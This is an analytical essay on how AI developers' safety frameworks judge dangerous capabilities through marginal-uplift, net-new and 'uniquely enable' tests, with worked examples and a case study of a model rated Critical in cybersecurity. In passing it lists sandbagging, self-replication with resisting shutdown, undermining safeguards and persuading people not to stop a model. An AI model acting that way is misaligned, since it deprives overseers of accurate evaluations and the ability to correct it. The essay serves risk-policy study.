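# Must an AI model uniquely enable a harm? Marginal-uplift tests in dangerous-capability evaluation

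## How a capability test becomes a decision about a model

Developers of advanced AI models use marginal-uplift tests to decide whether a model's ability to help someone cause a catastrophe counts against it. They compare what a would-be attacker could achieve with the model and without it. Developers, lawmakers and researchers disagree about how large the gap has to be. Under the most demanding rule, the ability counts against the model only if the harm could not have happened without it. Under other rules, it counts if the model makes the harm appreciably more likely, or contributes materially to it even though the attacker had other means.

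The harms are rare and very large. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most policies of this kind concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems that speed up AI research or slip out of human control. Comparing a model with existing means matters most for weapons and cyberattacks, because people made poisons and broke into computers long before language models existed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes dangers that AI worsens from dangers that AI would create, such as a system acting on its own against human interests. For dangers that AI worsens, it usually favors limits on the increase in risk over limits on the total.

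Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, set out their rules in frontier AI frameworks. These published policies tie dangerous capabilities to thresholds and to the safeguards each threshold requires. The first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published an early version of its own framework, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy and nine of them had set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that helped introduce the idea. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that defines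 thresholds and to comply with it. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also undertake to define risk tiers based on what a model can do.

### From threat scenario to release

The work starts with a threat scenario, which describes how a particular actor could cause a catastrophe with a model's help. Analysts can start from the catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to the help an attacker would need, or start from something a model does well and work forward to its misuse. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. A complete scenario specifies the actor, the tasks, the model capabilities the actor would exploit and the other tools involved. A novice making a known chemical weapon and a team of experts designing a new pathogen therefore belong to different scenarios, even if both use the same model.

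The developer uses the scenario to set a threshold, a level at which it must investigate further or add protection. Ideally the threshold would be an amount of risk. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures, which AI developers lack. Developers could instead use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is easy to measure, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Most use capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this as a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than computing power is, but is still an indirect proxy that can fail to account for how people will use the system.

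Capability evaluations then provide evidence of whether the model has reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, automated tests come first, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Slower "deep dives" can follow, such as probing by outside experts or studies in a working laboratory. The evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available supporting software, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

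The test results go in a Capabilities Report to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the group needs more evidence. No score triggers the decision by itself. If the model has crossed the threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways the harm could still come about and how well each safeguard blocks them. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, restricting access and protecting the model's files from theft. The group weighs the remaining risk and recommends release, further testing or different conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

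OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through this sequence in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. It delayed parts of the development and release, strengthened its safeguards and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests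 for harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. In August, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

A developer can compare a model with existing tools at several points along this chain. It may use the comparison to choose which threats to track, or write it into the threshold. It may also wait until a model has crossed the threshold, then compare the remaining risk with the risk that rivals' models already create. OpenAI does all three, but inconsistently. Its High threshold for biology requires a model to provide help beyond the tools available in 2021, while the Critical threshold that Astra crossed specifies only what a model must be able to do, with no baseline.

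### Why equal scores can hide unequal risks

Suppose two models each answer 85 of 100 questions correctly on the same virology exam. The first reproduces what is in standard textbooks, which the attacker already owns. The second can also work out why an experiment failed from a description of it. If failed experiments have been stopping the attacker, only the second model would help much, even though the two scores are the same. Microsoft's framework accounts for models like the first. According to METR, a model that answers questions about CBRN attacks with information already in public circulation stays in the framework's lowest tier.

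The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes the same point about biology in general. Information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and cannot get dangerous materials. The Forum therefore advises "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model helps with the steps that hold attackers back, such as acquiring equipment or troubleshooting a procedure. It also advises developers to treat a crossed biosafety threshold mainly as a reason to assess the model more closely or add safeguards.

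*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into the steps it requires and assigns each a probability of success. In an invented attack with four steps, a novice has a 0.9 chance of learning what to do, 0.5 of obtaining the materials, 0.04 of getting the laboratory work right and 0.5 of releasing the product. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the overall chance is their product, 0.009. The laboratory work is the bottleneck. An AI model that perfects the novice's textbook knowledge raises the first probability from 0.9 to 1 and the overall chance to only 0.010. If the model also raises the laboratory step from 0.04 to 0.4, the overall chance becomes 0.100.

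Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. An expert who already knows the theory and has a 0.4 chance in the laboratory has an overall chance of 0.100 without either model, and on these figures gains nothing from using them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds because they often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, and a developer that tests with the wrong one can underestimate the risk.

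### The chances with and without the model

Below, b is the actor's chance of success with the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge the developer assumes the actor has without the model under test, and w is the same actor's chance once the model is added. Everything else stays fixed, including money and time. Anthropic, for example, has assessed one of its CBRN thresholds by assuming that attackers have funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. With the deadline fixed, a model that saves time can also raise w, because an actor who works faster is more likely to finish within the year.

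Safeguards also affect w. An evaluator who tests a version of the model that rarely refuses is estimating w for an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards. The release decision depends on w with the safeguards in place, which should be lower.

Uplift is the gain from b to w, and there are two ways to express it:

- as a difference, w − b, the extra chance of success;
- as a ratio, w ÷ b, the factor by which the chance has grown.

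The table applies both to the invented attack and adds two further invented cases.

| Case | b | w | w − b | w ÷ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook model, novice | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1.1 |
| Troubleshooting model, novice | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 11 |
| Troubleshooting model, expert | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 1 |
| A very difficult attack | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 10 |
| A common fraud | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.25 |

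In the last two rows, the ratio is larger for the difficult attack, but the difference is larger for the fraud. The attack becomes ten times as likely but remains very unlikely, while the fraud becomes only a quarter more likely, which still means a hundred more successes per thousand attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for using the difference because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The ratio is still useful in practice because a trial usually covers only one step of an attack, and if the model doesn't affect the other steps, the ratio for that step is also the ratio for the whole attack. The same isn't true of the difference. In the novice's case, the probability of success rises by 0.36 at the laboratory step but by only 0.081 for the whole attack, with the other three steps unchanged.

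*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that analysts often define risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so uplift alone does not measure it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. In the simplest case, it equals the number of attempts, times w − b, times the harm from each success. If the model also leads more people to try, the marginal risk is larger than that product. The baseline needs stating because b depends on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers widely use the concept of marginal risk but measure it from different baselines. A developer that counts other companies' models among the attacker's existing tools will usually get a higher b, and so a smaller uplift, for the same model.

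Uniqueness is the limiting case in which b is close to zero and w is not. The difference, w − b, is then almost equal to w, so nearly all the risk in the scenario comes from the model. The ratio, w/b, grows without limit as b approaches zero and is undefined when b is exactly zero. Uplift can also be large without uniqueness. If b is 0.1 and w is 0.6, the model raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, even though one attacker in ten would have succeeded without it.

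### Four questions

Discussions of dangerous capabilities often treat four questions as one, though their answers can differ. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum explains "heightened marginal risk" as more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools, but in one of its examples explains it as an entirely new category of risk. A model could be far more effective than existing tools without creating a new category of risk.

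**Can the model do it?** An evaluator can answer this by measuring performance on a task, without estimating b. The browser and operating-system attacks settled the question for Astra.

**Is the threat new?** This question is about the scenario, so a developer can form a view before training any model. The test is whether people could already bring about the outcome, as described, with the tools they have. The answer can depend on how specific the description is. Chemical weapons have existed for a long time, for example, but a scenario in which unskilled individuals have them might be new. OpenAI uses a "net new" criterion of this sort when it chooses which dangers to track.

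Judging whether a model is necessary to a harm requires considering the attacker's other options, including rival models. Meta's most serious threshold refers to what AI would "uniquely enable". A threat can be new compared with a few years ago even if no single model is necessary to it, because several models may offer the same help.

**How much does the model add?** This is the size of w − b. Developers can estimate it with uplift trials, which compare a group that has the model with a group that does not. Someone must still decide how much uplift is too much, and the frameworks mostly describe that limit with adjectives instead of numbers. Amazon's threshold requires "material" uplift and Microsoft's requires "meaningful" uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a threshold worded like Amazon's for giving no figure, even though the trials it relies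 on would produce one.

Suppose the troubleshooting model from the table is released a month after a rival's equally able model, which anyone can download. The troubleshooting model can do the task. If no novice had a realistic chance in 2021, the threat is new compared with that baseline. The model is not necessary, since the novice could use the rival's. It adds 0.091 over textbooks and search engines, and close to nothing over the rival's model.

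## When a threat counts as new: the net-new test

Before setting thresholds, a developer has to decide which dangers its framework will cover. Meta and OpenAI have both published criteria that require a threat to be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it by other means. Neither company sets thresholds for a danger that fails this requirement, even if its models score highly on the relevant tests.

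### The criteria for inclusion

Meta (2025) listed four criteria in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which it published in February of that year. A risk has to meet all of them:

- plausible: analysts can trace a causal pathway to the catastrophe and simulate at least one threat scenario along it;
- catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible;
- net new: people cannot already bring about the outcome, as described, with the tools they have;
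- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI followed in April with five criteria, crediting Meta's framework in a footnote as a partial influence. It kept Meta's names for three of them and replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", which it defines in casualties and dollars. It also added "measurable", which requires that OpenAI be able to build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. Meta had included a weaker version of this requirement in its plausibility criterion, which asked for a scenario that Meta could simulate.

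Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document in April 2026, keeps the four criteria but rewords the net-new criterion. All three versions of that criterion begin "The outcome cannot currently be realized as described", and the table shows how each one continues.

| Part of the criterion | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
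| What the description contains | "(i.e. at that scale/ by that threat actor/ for that cost)" | "(including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost)" | "(e.g. at that scale / by that threat actor / for that cost)" |
| What people already have | "with existing tools and resources" | "with existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" | "with existing tools and resources" |
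| What the comparison leaves out | nothing | "but without access to frontier AI" | "but without access to general-purpose AI" |

The last row makes the most difference because, under Meta's 2025 wording, existing tools include any AI model already on the market. Suppose a rival releases a model that lets a small group carry out an attack that used to require a state laboratory. The attack would then be possible with existing tools, so it would no longer count as net new, and Meta could drop it from its framework just as it became easier to carry out. Meta said it might remove outcomes or scenarios that no longer met its criteria, but it did not discuss this case.

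OpenAI's wording avoids the problem because an attack that the small group could not carry out without frontier AI stays net new no matter how many companies release capable models. "New" here means that the attack is possible only with AI, even if AI has made it possible for years. Meta's 2026 wording works much the same way.

The two exclusions still treat some tools differently. A chatbot from several years ago is general-purpose AI but is no longer at the frontier. OpenAI's phrase, read literally, would count it as an existing tool, though the example date of 2021 suggests otherwise. Meta's phrase excludes the chatbot but not a specialised AI program, such as one that only designs proteins. The two can also differ on ordinary tools, since laboratory equipment that became cheap in 2024 counts as existing for Meta, but not for OpenAI if it treats 2021 as the cut-off. OpenAI gives that year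 only as an example here, but its High threshold for biology uses it as a fixed date.

### How the description decides the answer

Whether a threat is new depends heavily on the words "as described". A description is a set of conditions, such as who acts, on what scale and at what cost. The threat is net new if people could not already bring about any event that meets all of those conditions. Fewer events qualify with each added condition, so adding one can turn an old threat into a new one, but not the reverse.

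Suppose the cheapest way to forge 10,000 convincing banknotes in a month costs £50,000 and requires a trained printer. Then a machine comes out that lets anyone do it for £500.

| Description of the outcome | Possible before the machine? | Net new? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes 10,000 convincing notes in a month | Yes | No |
| An untrained person makes them for £500 | No | Yes |
| A trained printer makes them for £49,500 | No | Yes |

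Under the broad description, the threat isn't new, because trained printers could already make that many notes. Adding the untrained person and the £500 makes it new and captures what matters about the machine. The £49,500 description also makes the threat new, but it would do so even if the machine had cut the trained printer's costs by only 1%.

Almost any useful tool makes something slightly cheaper, faster or easier, so an analyst can nearly always describe a threat narrowly enough for it to count as new. If the analyst instead describes the outcome only as thousands of deaths, almost no threat counts as new, because people have already killed on that scale with armies and bombs.

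Such details make the threats that the companies do track new. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns known biological and chemical threats, and the new element is that novices could make them. Meta now covers large-scale fraud, including romance and investment scams that long predate language models. Its scenario requires the fraud to take significantly less money or time than criminals would need without frontier AI. In 2025, Meta instead compared the cost of two cyberattack scenarios with black-market prices. Those prices could fall as criminals adopted AI, which would make the same attack look less new.

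Meta's 2025 version opens the bracket with "i.e.", which implies that a description consists only of a scale, an actor and a cost. "Including" and "e.g." leave room for other details, such as speed or secrecy. But Meta's 2025 scenario for breaking into a well-protected company network already included speed, since it specified a low cost "and/or in short amount of time".

The severity criterion does not stop threat descriptions from becoming too narrow, because it applies to the outcome rather than the change AI makes. An attack that would kill thousands is severe whether AI cuts its cost by 1% or 99%. Meta's "significantly less" rules out trivial savings, but Meta gives no figure for what counts as significant. A better check on a detail in the description is whether it changes how many people could attempt the harm, or how often. Making forgery possible for anyone with £500 easily passes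 this check, but a 1% saving for trained printers does not.

OpenAI and Meta also write the threat descriptions to which they apply the test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, and Meta develops its scenarios in workshops that include outside experts when it considers them relevant. Neither process requires an outsider to agree with how broadly a threat is described.

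### The case for the criteria, and what they leave out

The companies defend their criteria mainly as a way to set priorities. OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its criteria identify the capabilities it should prepare for in advance. Meta argues that starting from outcomes lets it focus on the most urgent dangers and avoid inferring too much risk from a capability alone. It also wants to avoid holding back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk.

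A more specific argument for requiring novelty is that a developer controls its own model but not an attacker's other tools. If attackers could cause the same harm just as easily without AI, restricting the model would prevent little of it and still hinder legitimate users. Police and public-health agencies may be better placed to deal with such a danger. This argument is sound only if the description of the harm includes everything that AI changes. A developer that describes an old crime without its frequency could conclude that AI changes nothing, even if AI made the crime ten times as common.

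Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to requiring all five criteria at once. He thinks this limits the framework to specific, named and measurable dangers, when a very capable system may cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. Adding requirements can also make OpenAI more likely to miss a dangerous capability. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of correctly recognising that a dangerous capability meets each criterion, and its mistakes were independent, it would recognise all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and leave out about four dangerous capabilities in ten.

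Mowshowitz's main example is persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a persuasion category, whose Critical level described content able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 dropped the category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that this change downgraded mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

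OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. Mowshowitz concluded that the criterion they failed must be "instantaneous or irremediable". He accepts that a developer can reasonably set aside a harm that people can repair once it has started. But he argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, which would make its harm irremediable. He also criticises the removal of "unknown unknowns", which the first version had treated as a separate risk category. Nobody can trace a causal pathway for an unidentified danger, so it cannot meet the plausibility criterion.

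These examples count against the combined requirement more than against the net-new test. Neither persuasion nor unknown unknowns obviously fails for lack of novelty.

Part of the answer to Mowshowitz lies in the Research Categories, which OpenAI uses for capabilities that miss the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
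- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and better measurements for these areas, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. Some of the categories also affect decisions about a model. For example, if a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked area and can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would withstand an attempt to undermine them.

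The Research Categories, however, have no High or Critical thresholds. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to define them even for capabilities it cannot yet measure, since a lack of measurements does not remove the risk. The categories also omit persuasion and unknown unknowns. For unforeseen dangers, OpenAI relies on reviewing its tracked categories periodically and when it learns something significant. Meta similarly leaves harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly repair, to safety processes outside its framework.

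In May 2026, OpenAI covered harmful manipulation again in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it published to show how its practices align with Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework also covers loss of control, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

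### Existing routes and routes without precedent

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger that meets the criteria. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A risk vector is a way harm could occur. Critical capabilities could open a "qualitatively new threat vector", one with "no ready precedent". A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

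| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
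| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI can track only new threats and still define High by existing ones, because the net-new criterion applies to the whole description of a threat, including who can carry it out. Terrorists using a known pathogen are an existing route to harm, but novices who could make one would be a new route. A Critical model is supposed to add a new kind of route, as when an expert uses it to develop an unfamiliar pathogen. This distinction is not fully consistent, because a model that makes a regulated pathogen without human help also counts as Critical, although the pathogen is familiar.

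Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible but was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz worried that the High cybersecurity threshold might be too demanding and that models might move quickly from High to Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and named its first Critical model about seven months later.

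### How OpenAI justified Astra's designation

That model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Without waiting for a final judgement, it paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

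A model needs to meet only one of the two Critical conditions for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not say which one it relied on, but its summary of Astra's abilities closely matches the condition about unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The most direct evidence is that Astra used previously unknown flaws to attack a hardened browser and operating system in expert-led assessments. But the condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes only these two expert-led assessments, so OpenAI's conclusion involves a judgement that the ability extends to other systems.

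The announcement compares Astra's cyber abilities with those of only one other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High. On the benchmark of recently disclosed flaws, Astra made the target run an attacker's code much more often than Sol did, and it used far less output. Neither the August announcement nor OpenAI's safety overview at launch compares Astra with rival models, conventional hacking tools or teams of human experts.

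OpenAI's cyber threshold has no baseline, so it did not require such a comparison. But the phrase "no ready precedent" in the general definition of Critical implies a comparison with what came before. Human experts already find unknown flaws in popular software. Meta's 2025 scenario, for instance, concerns flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI describes attacks that use unknown flaws as "scarce", which implies that they occur. The attack alone therefore has a precedent, and the case for calling Astra's route new depends on one system being able to carry it out across many targets without a person guiding each step. Astra's gain over Sol supports a claim of rapid progress, but it does not measure what Astra adds to the means attackers already have.

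### Whether version 2 still applies

OpenAI announced changes to the framework two weeks before it designated Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document, because there were signs that Astra might be Critical and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported OpenAI's view that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The planned revision would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. OpenAI did not announce any change to the five inclusion criteria.

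Astra's designation still came under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September links to that version and repeats its Critical conditions for cybersecurity almost word for word. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from research to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework, so the net-new criterion seems to remain in force.

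## The uniqueness test: harm that would not occur without this model

In the February 2025 version of Meta's framework, a model reaches Critical, the most serious of three levels, only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In an appendix, Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. Such a model meets the Critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

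The second half of the definition requires only that the model be necessary. The first half seems to require more, because something can be necessary without controlling the outcome. Every cyberattack needs electricity, for example, but the power company is not the controlling factor. Meta does not explain "controlling", and it states the threshold itself in terms of necessity, so necessity is the better guide to what the test requires.

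### The levels and the assessment

| Level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario that could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stops development and limits access to a few experts |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any | Withholds release, limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to Moderate |
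| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Releases the model, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release |

Meta gives no figure for "significant". It explains in a footnote that evaluation methods are not yet good enough to produce one, so experts discuss the evidence and senior managers approve the final judgement.

The condition about mitigation makes Critical harder to reach. Meta could keep a dangerous model below that level by planning a narrower deployment, such as internal use only, or by adding safeguards that make the model much less useful. The framework is also inconsistent about this condition. In one passage, every uniquely enabling model is Critical and mitigation affects only whether development stops, but in another, a model is Critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk further.

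The assessment has several stages:

1. Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and uses it to predict how the new model will perform.
2. It tests an early saved version of the model for the "enabling capabilities" that each scenario requires. When the scenario is a small group with limited skills trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon, these include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty.
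3. If the model is not good enough at these, Meta continues training and testing it. Meta may also run uplift studies to decide between High and Moderate.
4. If the model has all the enabling capabilities, Meta tests whether it would enable the scenario itself.
5. If the model appears to uniquely enable the scenario, Meta pauses development, tries to reduce the risk to Moderate and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe.
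6. If Meta finds another barrier, it adds a new scenario to the framework and assesses the model again. If it finds none, it does not develop the model further until it has adequate mitigations.

Meta looks for other barriers because each scenario covers only one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, and a group that succeeds at one part may still fail at the next. Under Meta's updated framework, finding such a barrier can lower a model's rating from Critical to High without any change to the model. That is reasonable if the barrier is real, but Meta decides both whether it is real and how to describe it.

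The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects to requiring a model to have all the enabling capabilities. A model that helps with only one important step would not meet this requirement, so fewer models would need mitigations. This is accurate for Meta's Critical rating but not for High. A model that greatly improves an attacker's performance on one key task can still be rated High, and Meta would then have to reduce the risk before releasing it.

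### Three ways to read "uniquely"

The Center for AI Policy also finds the word "uniquely" unclear. It asks whether a model would still count as uniquely enabling if another model could do the same, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon themselves. The answers depend on which alternatives matter:

- **No other means at all.** The model is unique only if nothing and nobody else can do what it does.
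- **No other AI model.** Human experts and ordinary tools do not count as alternatives, but any comparable AI model does.
- **No other route for this actor.** An alternative counts only if the attacker in the scenario could use it.

Suppose the attacker is a small group without scientific training. The table shows whether Meta's model would be unique if exactly one alternative existed.

| The only alternative | No other means | No other AI model | No other route for this actor |
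|---|---|---|---|
| A government laboratory that would never help the group | Not unique | Unique | Unique |
| A rival's model, open only to customers the rival has checked | Not unique | Not unique | Unique |
| A rival's model that anyone can download | Not unique | Not unique | Not unique |

Meta's definition best supports the actor-based reading. It depends on whether "a specified threat scenario" would occur, and a scenario includes who is acting. The government laboratory's abilities do not help the small group, so the scenario would still not occur without Meta's model. Meta also lets evaluators consider an actor's money and access to computing power, materials and laboratories, which would be irrelevant if any capability anywhere in the world counted.

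The words "this particular model" mean that the harm must depend on the model being evaluated, not on AI in general. On this reading, the answer to the Center for AI Policy's questions is that a rival's model defeats uniqueness if the attacker could use it to carry out the scenario, and human experts defeat it only if the attacker could recruit them. Meta does not give these answers itself, and someone applying the framework could reasonably choose differently.

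The word "would" in Meta's definition creates another difficulty. A group might be able to hire a chemist but decide against it because the chemist could report them to the police. If the group would go ahead with a model's help, the scenario would not occur without the model, even though it could. Read literally, the definition makes that model uniquely enabling. But capability tests measure what people can do with a model, and provide little evidence about which alternatives an attacker would refuse to try.

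### A model that fits no level

Suppose Meta's model enables the scenario, but so does a rival's open-weight model that the same attacker could easily use. Meta's model isn't Critical, because the scenario could go ahead without it. It isn't High either, because a High model "does not enable execution of any threat scenario" that could be enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves Moderate, which requires the model to give no significant uplift.

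Whether a model uniquely enables a harm depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 0.01 chance of success with textbooks and the internet, and a 0.60 chance with either Meta's model or another company's. Suppose also that having both models adds nothing, and that Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta's model then raises the chance of success by 0.59 if the attacker would otherwise have only textbooks and the internet, but does not raise it if the attacker already has the other company's model.

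| Has the rival released its model? | What the attacker has without Meta's model | Gain from Meta's model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Textbooks and the internet | 0.59 | Critical |
| Yes | Textbooks and the internet | 0.59 | None fits |
| Yes | Textbooks, the internet and the rival's model | 0 | Moderate |

Meta's definition of an uplift study supports the last row, because the comparison group has "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Once the rival has released its model, Meta's model would therefore show no uplift and could be rated Moderate. It would go from "stop development" to "release", skipping High, without becoming any less capable.

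A moderate rating does not oblige Meta to release a model, since its leadership can still request more tests or mitigations. But the framework contains no instruction to hold back a model in this position.

Meta may have worded High carelessly. If "does not enable" means "does not uniquely enable", the model in the second row becomes High, because it gives a large uplift over textbooks and the internet. This reading has some support, since Meta also drops "uniquely" when it describes the later tests of a scenario. But it doesn't change the last row, where the rival's model has removed the uplift. In April 2026, Meta made "substantially contribute" its main standard and kept unique enabling as one way to reach Critical.

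### Whether High and Critical differ in practice

A commenter on an online forum raised almost the opposite problem, that too many models might count as Critical. As with the net-new test, a small saving can count as something new if the harm is described narrowly enough. People have already carried out biological attacks, such as the anthrax attacks in the United States, but a model that makes such an attack cheaper uniquely enables it on some budget that used to be too small. By this reasoning, any model that gives uplift towards an existing threat would count as Critical, leaving no models in the High category.

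The objection would be strongest if Meta could choose the budget after seeing what the model can do, but Meta writes its scenarios in advance. A model can also give uplift without meeting every condition in a scenario. One scenario requires the model to fully automate an attack on a well-protected company network for significantly less than black-market prices. A model that automates half the operation could help a criminal a great deal without enabling that scenario, so it could be rated High.

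In some of the other scenarios, the gap between giving significant uplift and enabling the scenario is much smaller. The commenter is nearly right about one of them, in which a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a new biological agent. A model that gives this group significant uplift would probably also meaningfully accelerate its work. The uplift would then be enough to carry out the scenario, and the model would go straight to Critical if the group had no other way to get the same acceleration.

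### Why "not unique" does not mean "not usable"

Meta concludes that a model "cannot be used to realize the catastrophic outcome" if it does not uniquely enable an essential step toward that outcome, because that step remains a barrier.

This doesn't follow if the attacker has another way past the barrier. Suppose burglars need to get through a locked door to reach a safe. A new device might open the door, and so might a stolen key. There are four possibilities:

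| Does the device open the door? | Do the burglars have the key? | Does the device uniquely enable entry? | Is the door still a barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | Yes |

In three of the four cases, the device does not uniquely enable entry. Meta's conclusion is correct in only one of them, where the burglars have neither a working device nor a key. If they have both, they can use the device even though they don't need it. If only the key opens the door, they still get in, and the device might help them open the safe.

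The same mistake is possible with an AI model. For example, a rival's model might enable an attacker to complete the laboratory work, while Meta's model helps with planning. Meta's model would not uniquely enable the laboratory work, and might not enable it at all, but the attacker could still use Meta's model to bring about the catastrophe. Meta needs to know whether the attacker would still be stuck at the laboratory work after trying every available means, which a test of Meta's model alone cannot establish.

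Meta's net-new criterion partly fills the gap, because it limits the framework to outcomes that people cannot already bring about. If the attacker had no other way past the essential step, a model that enabled it would do so uniquely, and Meta's conclusion would be valid. But the criterion applies to the whole outcome, which may be out of reach because of one difficult step even though attackers have several ways past another. A rival's new model can also give attackers a way past a step that used to stop them.

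### The argument for the test

There is still a serious argument for asking whether a harm depends on one model. Meta does not set it out formally, but its strongest version has three premises:

1. Safeguards are costly.
2. Those costs are justified only if the safeguards prevent harm.
3. Withholding something that attackers can get elsewhere prevents no harm.

The conclusion is that a developer should withhold a model only if the harm would not occur without it.

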